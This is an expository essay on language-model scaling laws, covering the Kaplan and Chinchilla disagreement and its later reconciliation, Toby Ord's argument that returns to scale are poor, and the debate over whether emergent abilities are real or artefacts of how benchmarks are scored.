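Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave very different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. They used three methods to find the best way to split a compute budget between parameters and text.

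The first method trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. Within a budget, the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text, so the loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. The third method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

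L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. OpenAI's formula has no floor, which matters a great deal when judging returns to scale.

All three methods implied that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. The best model size was proportional to compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. At an exponent of 0.50, a model trained with ten times the compute should have 3.2 times the parameters and train on 3.2 times the text. The second method gave similar results on other data, with exponents of 0.50 for a different web collection and 0.53 for computer code.

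By this standard, developers had been training models that were far too large for the amount of text used. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, but a model of its size needed 3.7 trillion by the first method. The team compared the two rules at a budget of 10²¹ operations, where OpenAI's rule gave about 4.7 billion parameters and the team's own gave about 2.9 billion. It trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The team tested its rule at full scale with Chinchilla, which also did better than the much larger Gopher on most benchmarks.

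### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warmup period at the start of training, then reduce it gradually. OpenAI had planned that reduction for runs of about 130 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Loss measured early in such a run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, which makes training on less text look worse than it is.

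Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started with settings close to OpenAI's and changed them in stages. The table gives their results on one of two text collections. The best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the exponent shown.

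| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Settings close to OpenAI's | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the network's final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate reduction to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings to each model size, with no learning-rate reduction | 0.50 |

The starting value of 0.84 is close to OpenAI's first measurement of 0.88, which an adjustment for training efficiency then lowered to 0.73. DeepMind's explanation depended on matching the learning-rate reduction to each run, but that change had the smallest effect. The final setup reached DeepMind's exponent without reducing the learning rate at all.

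Counting the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token, made the biggest single change. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute estimates, which understated compute by roughly 10% for the largest models in the new experiments and 90% for the smallest. Long warmup distorted the results in the same direction, because small models had to train on more text than they should have needed in order to finish it.

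Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They took DeepMind's formula, removed the embedding parameters from the counts, and simulated models in OpenAI's size range. The simulations gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants used. They also trained five tiny models and analyzed the same runs twice, getting an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

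Counting accounts for less than half of the total drop in the table, so Porian and colleagues attribute less of the disagreement to it than Pearce and Song do. But both studies support DeepMind's advice and trace the problem to small models, where the parts OpenAI left out are a large share of the whole. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the two ways of counting give almost the same number.

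### The correction to DeepMind's formula

DeepMind's third method also had problems. It gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. The third method's margin of error was suspiciously narrow, with the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of the DeepMind paper's data from a graph, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and got constants noticeably different from DeepMind's. They calculated that a margin of error as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

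The discrepancy had two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The fitting software had also stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the second mistake. With both problems fixed, the third method also recommends about 20 tokens per parameter.

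The table compares the published constants with the corrected ones. The last four rows apply each formula to a model the size of GPT-2 and to one with 1.8 trillion parameters, the estimated size of GPT-4, assuming 300 billion tokens of training text for both.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α (size) | 0.34 | 0.348 |
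| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β (text) | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Size term at 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Size term at 1.8 trillion parameters | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Total loss at 1.5 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| Total loss at 1.8 trillion parameters | 1.97 | 1.98 |

The correction substantially changes the loss floor and the data term but hardly affects the size term, so the mistake doesn't matter much for estimating returns to model size.

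Researchers are still refining these formulas. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the usual fitting procedure tries thousands of starting points on a grid whose limits and spacing are "entirely heuristic". *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted DeepMind's and OpenAI's formulas to models that shared one ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted the loss of models with other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for DeepMind's formula and 0.50 for OpenAI's. *Skaling* (2026) proposed a hybrid of the two that cut the prediction error for larger models by about two thirds on one set of training runs.

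### How much loss the extra parameters remove

Under OpenAI's law, doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5%, whereas proportional returns would halve it. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the law as one of diminishing returns, in which each doubling reduces the loss by only a few per cent.

OpenAI's law probably predicts too low a loss for the largest models. Extended to 1.8 trillion parameters, it gives a loss of 1.34, which is below the team's rough estimate of the lowest achievable loss, 1.7. The team calculated that its trends would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, because its recommended training runs would by then use too little text to reach the loss that the compute law predicted.

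DeepMind's formula gives a smaller gain. With either set of constants, increasing the parameter count from 1.5 billion to 1.8 trillion on the same text lowers the total loss by about an eighth. Most of the remaining loss is the floor, which no model can remove.

Ignoring the floor and comparing only the size term is fairer to larger models. That term falls from about 0.31 to 0.03, so the larger model eliminates more than 90% of the loss that comes from having too few parameters. But it has 1,200 times as many parameters, so proportional returns would have shrunk the term 1,200-fold. Halving the size term takes between seven and eight times as many parameters. Each parameter added to the larger model lowers the loss by only about one 13,000th as much as one added to the smaller model.

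Loss still improves less than proportionally with parameter count when the larger model also trains on more text. If it trains on 13 trillion tokens, the leaked figure for GPT-4, its loss above the floor is 0.06 under the corrected constants, compared with 0.44 for the smaller model trained on 300 billion tokens. That is a 7.4-fold improvement for 1,200 times the parameters, an elasticity of 0.28, even though this calculation attributes the effect of 43 times as much text to the parameters.

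These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the data, since DeepMind's largest experimental model had 16 billion parameters. They also treat GPT-4 as a dense model. Using its estimated 280 billion active parameters instead would make the size term about 0.05. Even allowing for both problems, returns to model size measured by loss are far below proportional, a finding about as well supported as any in the debate.

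### Toby Ord's argument that the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that the scaling laws describe very poor returns, although people have taken them as good news. The best-known graphs, from OpenAI's 2020 paper, show loss falling in a straight line from corner to corner, but both axes are logarithmic and cover very different ranges. On the compute graph, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million.

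Ord then inverts the laws to show how much compute, text and model size a given improvement requires. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, because 1/0.050 is 20. The parameters needed grow as about the 13th power and the text as about the 11th. Computer scientists often consider a problem manageable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

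Epoch AI estimated that better training methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Ord thinks the difficulty remains. Every point on the curve takes less compute, but each improvement still requires the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one.

The million-fold figure matches the graph, but it is a poor guide to further reductions in loss because loss has a floor. If the floor is 1.7, a model with a loss of 3 can't halve it again, since that would take it to 1.5. If only the loss above 1.7 counts, the fall from 6 to 3 was a fall from 4.3 to 1.3, which is more than a halving.

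Pearce and Song recommend including a floor for this reason. In their calculations, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.155 or −0.178, depending on whose constants they use. Halving that part of the loss therefore takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, far less than a factor of a million. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, so each generation should have removed about half of the remaining loss above the floor.

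Ord also argues that DeepMind's results make matters worse, because the line on its graph of loss against compute bends and so falls more slowly than a power law would. A floor on loss would produce this bend by itself, because total loss levels off as it approaches the floor even if the avoidable part keeps shrinking at a steady rate. Porian and colleagues saw a similar bend in their runs and found that a power law with a floor fitted it fairly well.

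Ord is right that the returns are poor, but the most striking number makes them look worse than they are. Including the loss floor raises the elasticity of the improvement with respect to parameters from 0.076 to about 0.35, which is still well below 1.

### What a lower loss is worth

People who use language models want correct answers and working code, and a scaling law for loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, doesn't guarantee either. New abilities may therefore not keep arriving as loss falls. The same gap is equally a problem for Ord's pessimism, because if loss is a bad measure of usefulness, slow progress in loss needn't mean slow progress in usefulness.

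A small change in loss could hide a large change in what a model can do, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens don't require difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a new model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. In OpenAI's experiments, retraining a model from different random starting values changed the loss by about 0.02, so an improvement of this size might not be visible on a loss curve.

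Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a smooth fall in loss could hide jumps in capability. They compared it to the smooth growth of an economy, which does not show the particular inventions behind it. Whether benchmark scores actually jump while loss falls smoothly depends partly on how the tests are scored.

The same reasoning can support a much more pessimistic forecast. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling and that a model able to predict text perfectly would have a large share of all human abilities, but doubted that the improvements would come soon enough to matter. The most important abilities might depend on removing the last small amount of loss above the floor, which under a power law requires by far the largest increase in scale. The post was responding to enthusiasts such as Gwern, who had pointed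 out that GPT-3 was already clearly more capable than GPT-2. That improvement is evidence that some useful abilities appear before this last stage, but it doesn't show how many depend on reaching it.

Scaling has also been defended on economic grounds, despite poor technical returns. In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, which is a strong form of diminishing returns. But Altman also claimed that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so OpenAI saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially.

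Taken literally, the two statements imply that value eventually grows faster than in proportion to resources. If intelligence were the logarithm of resources, and value were only exponential in intelligence, value would be a fixed power of resources, and that power could be below 1. Value that grew super-exponentially with intelligence would eventually outgrow any such power. But Altman gave no measurements of intelligence or value, and OpenAI depends on investors who believe the conclusion.

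Under the loss formulas, a model's value would rise in proportion to its parameters only if each halving of the loss above the floor made it seven to eight times as valuable. To keep pace with training compute, each halving would have to make it 50 to 90 times as valuable. This is possible, because a model that makes slightly too many mistakes to be trusted with a job may be worth very little, while a somewhat better one may be worth a worker's salary. Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures, and thinks this would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can.

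There is little direct evidence. In a February 2026 discussion with Ord, Ben West pointed to two OpenAI graphs showing that the company's compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). If the compute caused the revenue, revenue would rise almost exactly in proportion to compute. Ord found that hard to believe, because loss responds weakly to compute and many other things affect sales. Revenue might instead determine how much compute OpenAI could afford, or the company might set its prices to cover what it had spent. Ord's doubts seem justified, because the graphs would look the same whether compute was driving revenue or revenue was driving compute.

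## Benchmark scores that jumped as models grew

Loss falls smoothly as models get larger, but scores on some tasks jumped suddenly. The best-known early examples came from GPT-3 in 2020, and within two years researchers had reported more than a hundred examples.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and seven smaller models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. On most tests, scores rose fairly smoothly with size, but arithmetic was an exception. The team generated 2,000 examples of each of ten types of problem, such as adding two numbers below 1,000. The prompt contained 50 solved problems, and only an exactly correct answer counted.

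The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems and fewer than 10% of every other type of problem. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, solved all of the two-digit additions, about 80% of the three-digit additions and about a quarter of the four-digit additions.

Memorised answers don't explain this. The team searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. The model also often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

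These arithmetic scores are a good test of whether performance rose more than proportionally with model size. Random guesses at a sum are almost never right, so there is little doubt that the baseline is close to 0%. The table gives scores as percentages, and each elasticity compares a row with the one above it.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Elasticity | Three-digit addition | Elasticity | Two-digit multiplication | Elasticity |
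|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | | 0.15 | | 1.35 | |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.07 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.52 | 2.7 | −0.09 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.13 | 2.85 | 0.10 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 4.25 | 0.55 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 6.1 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 2.32 | 8.4 | 3.37 | 7.05 | 0.22 |
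| 175 billion | 100 | 0.23 | 80.4 | 0.87 | 29.2 | 0.55 |

The three-digit addition score rose from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to 80.4% in a model 13.5 times as large. That is a 9.6-fold increase, slightly less than proportional to model size. The score grew faster relative to model size on the previous step, from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters, when it rose ninefold while the size roughly doubled. The two-digit addition score also grew much faster than proportionally on that step, and its final elasticity is low partly because it reached 100%. The two-digit multiplication score never grew faster than proportionally.

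The steep step doesn't depend on having 50 examples in the prompt. With no solved examples, two-digit addition rose from 2.5% to 15.4% between the same two models, an elasticity of 2.7. With one example it rose from 19.6% to 73.0%, an elasticity of 2.0. (Oddly, the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with 50.)

The elasticities above 1 among the smallest models mean very little, because scores of 0.15% and 0.45% are only three and nine right answers out of 2,000. The rise from 18 right answers to 168 at 13 billion parameters is far too large to come from the choice of questions. Luck in training could still explain part of it, since the curve has only one model at each size.

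Over longer ranges, whether the three-digit addition score rises more than proportionally with parameter count depends on the starting point. From 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, its elasticity is 1.38, clearly above 1, but from 125 million to 175 billion it is 0.87. The elasticity for two-digit addition is below 1 over both ranges, at 0.65 and 0.54.

OpenAI also trained nothing between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last row gives only an average over that range. If a 60-billion-parameter model would have scored 80%, the elasticity would have been about 1.5 up to that size and close to zero after it. Some other model families did level off early. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) found little improvement above 30 billion parameters on its own arithmetic test, and Meta's Galactica scored the same at 120 billion as at 30 billion.

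Small and large models seemed to differ in kind on factual questions as well as arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models from the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest gave no significant probability to either right answer. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two questions. Loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size, although the models' behaviour seemed to pass through distinct stages.

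### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued from such results in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a large model's overall loss well, but not its performance on a specific task. They compared this to the weather, where daily conditions are harder to predict than seasonal averages.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) gives two examples besides GPT-3's three-digit addition. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. Google's models for writing computer programs improved very little as they grew about a hundredfold, but the share of their programs that solved the problem then rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters.

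Neither example is good evidence that scores rise more than proportionally with model size. The programming score has an elasticity of about 1.1, but because "6%" and "13%" are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3. If a 6-billion-parameter Gopher scored 30% on MMLU, the score doubled while the model grew 47-fold, an elasticity of 0.18. Counting only the points above chance raises this to 0.51, or to 0.93 if the smaller model scored 26%, closer to guessing.

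Ganguli and colleagues were mainly concerned that a developer can calculate the loss a model will reach for a given budget without knowing which abilities, including harmful ones, the model will have. This problem arises whenever gains are abrupt, even if they are less than proportional to model size. The researchers did not claim to know when or why abilities jump.

### BIG-bench and its measure of breakthroughs

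The much broader Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, followed later in 2022. For it, 450 researchers from 132 institutions assembled 204 tasks that they believed were too hard for the models of the time. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. According to Quanta Magazine, performance on most tasks improved smoothly as the models grew, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped.

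The BIG-bench team called this "breakthrough" behaviour and used two formulas to separate it from steady improvement, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, later applied to their own experiments. The formulas start from a task's scores, listed from the smallest model to the largest, and the difference between each score and the next:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared differences)

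breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared differences)

Here I is the highest score minus the lowest, and is negative if the lowest score came from a larger model than the highest did. When a score rises by the same amount at every step, both measures equal the number of steps. One big jump raises the mean of the squared differences but barely affects their median, so linearity falls and breakthroughness rises sharply.

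The table applies the formulas to GPT-3's eight sizes. Eight sizes make seven steps, so a perfectly even rise would score 7 on both measures. The table includes TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge on which GPT-3's score rose from 7% to 71%, and two invented sets of scores for comparison.

| Scores at GPT-3's eight sizes | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis (invented) | 5.9 | 9.3 |
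| Two-digit multiplication | 3.3 | 20 |
| Exactly proportional to parameters (invented) | 2.9 | 125 |
| Three-digit addition | 2.9 | 321 |

The measures distinguish TriviaQA from three-digit addition, but the formulas don't account for the gaps between model sizes. GPT-3's sizes jump from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, so a score that grows only in proportion to size also looks like a breakthrough. A task can therefore have high breakthroughness whether its score grows more slowly than model size, in proportion to it, or faster. The value of 321 is also sensitive to small changes in scores, because the median step used to calculate it is a quarter of a percentage point, or five answers out of 2,000.

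*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, reports that tasks relying heavily on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually. Breakthroughs were typical of tasks with several steps or components, and of tasks with brittle metrics, where a small error can lose all the credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and "modified arithmetic" among the tasks with high breakthroughness.

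### The definition of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected these findings in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Most later work uses this definition. They added that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

They illustrated the definition with eight tasks, on which they compared five families of models.

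| Task | What the model has to do | Where scores rose clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic | Add and subtract three-digit numbers, multiply two-digit ones | GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, LaMDA at 68 billion |
| Phonetic transliteration | Convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet | About the same sizes as for arithmetic |
| Word unscrambling | Recover a word from its shuffled letters | About the same sizes as for arithmetic |
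| Persian questions | Answer questions in Persian | PaLM at 62 billion |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions truthfully | Gopher at 280 billion |
| Grounded conceptual mappings | Learn to apply ideas such as compass directions to a grid made of text | GPT-3 at 175 billion |
| MMLU | Answer exam-style questions in 57 subjects | Chinchilla at 70 billion, GPT-3 at 175 billion, Gopher at 280 billion |
| Word in Context | Work out the meaning of a word from its context | PaLM at 540 billion |

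The arithmetic row alone shows that no single parameter count is the threshold for every model family. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 models before their scores jumped. Training compute doesn't give a common threshold either. A 29-billion-parameter LaMDA still scored close to zero, although Google used about as much compute to train it as OpenAI used for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Google trained that LaMDA on less than half as much text.

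Word in Context shows how misleading a flat curve can be. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed the task. PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, then succeeded at 540 billion parameters. PaLM had also trained on more than twice as much text as GPT-3, so its size may not have been the only reason.

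Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 as emergent, including 42 on which only PaLM models rose above chance. Another 58 improved smoothly, 45 stayed at chance for every model, and 40 fit none of these groups. This count doesn't match the usual summary that most BIG-bench tasks improved smoothly. The sorting involved judgement because there is no exact line between "near random" and "above random", and two of the researchers had to agree on every task they called emergent. They listed identifying chemical elements as a smooth task, although BIG-bench had rated it high on breakthroughness.

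No one type of task stood out as the source of the jumps. The share of emergent tasks was highest in analogies, telling word senses apart, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was relatively low in arithmetic and mathematics, which surprised the researchers because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples. On MMLU, gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and smallest in science and mathematics.

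### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it has no effect or does harm until a model is large enough. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate steps and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only in LaMDA models with at least 68 billion parameters. Google researchers also further trained models on tasks phrased as instructions. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at 68 billion.

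The model size at which a technique began to help varied widely. Training LaMDA to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" improved its eight-digit addition starting at 40 million parameters. Adding explanations after the answers in a prompt helped Gopher only at 280 billion parameters, 7,000 times as many. In Anthropic's models, asking a model whether its own proposed answer was true became a better guide to its reliability than the standard method only at 52 billion.

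Thresholds for prompting techniques are weaker evidence of sudden change than thresholds for tasks. Suppose scores with chain-of-thought prompting start lower than scores without it but improve faster with model size. The two curves must cross somewhere, and the technique will start to help at that point, even if both curves are smooth. The threshold is still useful to know, because someone who tested chain-of-thought prompting only on small models would have concluded that it didn't help.

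### What Wei and colleagues said about thresholds and metrics

Wei and colleagues expected better training data, model designs and methods to lower the number of parameters at which abilities appear. They noted that PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, had already beaten chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where other, larger models had not. They also warned that some abilities might never appear, and that others might appear but stop improving before they became useful.

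"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) offers only tentative explanations for the jumps. A problem that takes many sequential steps might need a network with at least about as many layers, and answering factual questions might need enough parameters to store the facts. Neither idea predicts the model size at which a particular score should jump.

The researchers recognised that the scoring method could create part of the effect. On the six BIG-bench tasks they examined, loss improved while the ordinary scores stayed flat. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. The jumps also remained when they rescored three written-answer tasks with metrics that award partial credit. Critics soon made a much stronger case that the choice of metric was responsible for the jumps.

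### What these comparisons can't establish

The model families had too few sizes to locate a threshold precisely. PaLM came in three sizes, and the comparison used four each from Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla's threshold of 70 billion parameters on MMLU shows only that the ability appeared between 7.1 billion and 70 billion. Scores might have risen steadily across that tenfold range.

Parameter count was rarely the only difference between models. DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on almost seven times as much text as the 7.1-billion-parameter version, using about 66 times the compute. Google more than doubled the training text between the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA, which failed at arithmetic, and the 68-billion-parameter version, which succeeded. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate, although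 the larger models still took more compute to train. Wei and colleagues accepted that no single measure of scale is adequate, and suggested treating emergence as the result of many correlated variables.

BIG-bench's contributors looked for problems that models couldn't yet solve, so many tasks started near zero, where a later success is most likely to look like a jump. Wei and colleagues then chose their eight graphs because the graphs showed emergence. These examples can show that jumps happened, but not how much of a model's overall ability develops in jumps.

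Testing models partway through training supplies some of the missing data points. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested saved versions of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared 12 BIG-bench tasks that improved steadily with size and 6 that showed breakthroughs. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose strongly once a model's loss fell below about 2.1, which corresponds to a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 8. Scores on these tasks appeared to jump from one size of fully trained model to the next, but they rose continuously during training.

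This is good evidence that widely spaced sizes can make improvement look more sudden than it is. But it comes from a small group of multiple-choice tasks, and the scores on individual tasks fluctuated a lot during training. A smooth curve over training time also doesn't prove that the curve over model size would be smooth with models at every size in between. Xia and colleagues thought the learning curve for a particular task was still hard to predict.

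### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Wei and colleagues list five BIG-bench tasks where this happened, one on film recommendations and four on social bias. The format of the test seems to have mattered, because a second version of one of the bias tests appears on their list of tasks that improved smoothly. Larger models also did better on WinoGender, a different test of gender bias.

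On TruthfulQA, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. A model that predicts human text better may also reproduce popular mistakes better. But the benchmark's creators had selected questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, which makes these models look worse than they would on a neutral set. Gopher later scored more than 20 percentage points above chance on a multiple-choice version, but only at its largest size. The GPT-3 and Gopher results don't show a single curve that falls and then rises, because they come from different models and different forms of the test.

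Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, is hard to produce on purpose. Xia and colleagues expected that larger models might be worse at predicting text with random tokens mixed in. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens, but larger models still predicted the text better, even when all of it was random. They produced inverse scaling only by generating text that favoured words that were likely under a 125-million-parameter model but not under a 30-billion-parameter one. The resulting passages were grammatical but made little sense, so the lower probability that larger models gave them was an improvement.

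Averaging could also produce a dip followed by a recovery, called U-shaped scaling. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models many times at each size and tested whether they could count beyond the lengths seen in training. Average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because a smaller proportion of runs succeeded, while the average among successful runs did not fall. Readers can't tell from a curve based on one run per size, like GPT-3's, whether a dip reflects such a change or a real loss of ability.

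Mixing easy and hard questions can also hide changes. Berti and colleagues describe benchmarks on which, as models grow, scores on some questions fall and then rise, while scores on others rise and then fall. These trends can cancel out, so the overall score may stay nearly flat before a jump even when the questions the models get right change a lot.

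## Re-scoring the same answers with other metrics

If scoring rules create the jumps, scoring the same answers by a different rule should remove them. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University tested this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that models' predictions improve gradually with size, and that many reported jumps come from metrics that make this improvement look sudden.

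### How a smooth fall in loss can look like a jump

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power of its size:

loss = (c / N)^a.

The exponent a sets how quickly the loss falls, and c is the model size at which it equals 1. There is no floor, because a sum has only one right answer and a good enough model could be certain of it. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token, so

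p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(c / N)^a).

Exact match requires all L tokens of an answer to be right. If the chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others, then

accuracy = p^L = exp(−L × (c / N)^a).

The table works through an invented case in which c is 1 billion parameters and a is 0.5.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One-token answers right | Five-token answers right | Wrong tokens per five-token answer |
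|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.48 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.16 |

These imaginary models improve gradually: the loss falls by the same factor at every step, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily too. But on five-token answers, a tester would see two failing models, then a score of 21%, then 61%.

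In this formula, longer answers shift the curve toward larger models without changing its shape. Slides on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* from a Stanford reading group in March 2026 show this by rewriting the formula in terms of the logarithm of model size. Multiplying L by 5 shifts the whole curve to models 5^(1/a) times as large, or 25 times in the example. A 25-billion-parameter model therefore gets 37% of five-token answers right, just as a 1-billion-parameter model does with one-token answers. Longer answers look more like emergence because the long flat stretch at the start now falls within the range of sizes that people test. Miranda said in a 2024 interview with AIhub that the formula predicts a sharp rise even for single-token answers.

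Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but say that the approximation still broadly matches published results. Addition is one example of this dependence, because a single failure to carry can make several digits wrong. If errors always occurred together, a model would get the whole answer either right or wrong, and the length of the answer would not affect accuracy.

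### When accuracy grows faster than model size

The paper doesn't ask whether accuracy in its formula ever grows more than proportionally with model size. The derivation that follows is an addition to it. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(accuracy) = −L × (c / N)^a.

A 1% increase in N lowers (c / N)^a by about a per cent, so it brings ln(accuracy) closer to zero by a per cent of its distance from zero. That is also the percentage growth in accuracy, so

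elasticity = a × (−ln(accuracy)).

At a given accuracy, elasticity doesn't depend on the answer length or the constant c. It is above 1 only while accuracy is below exp(−1/a), and it falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, accuracy rises fastest when it is at 37%, where a tenfold increase in size would add about 85 × a percentage points if the slope held.

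| Size exponent, a | Growth is faster than proportional below | Fastest climb per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 (OpenAI's law for general text) | 0.0002% | 6 points |
| 0.35 (DeepMind's law, loss above the floor) | 6% | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 42 points |
| 0.95 | 35% | 80 points |

With OpenAI's exponent of 0.076, accuracy grows faster than model size only while the model gets fewer than about 2 answers in a million right. No ordinary benchmark could detect accuracy that low, and the score could never rise by more than about 6 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. Exact-match scoring alone therefore can't produce the jumps that researchers measured from the slow, smooth fall in loss on general text. The loss on the tested answers must have fallen much faster than the loss on general text.

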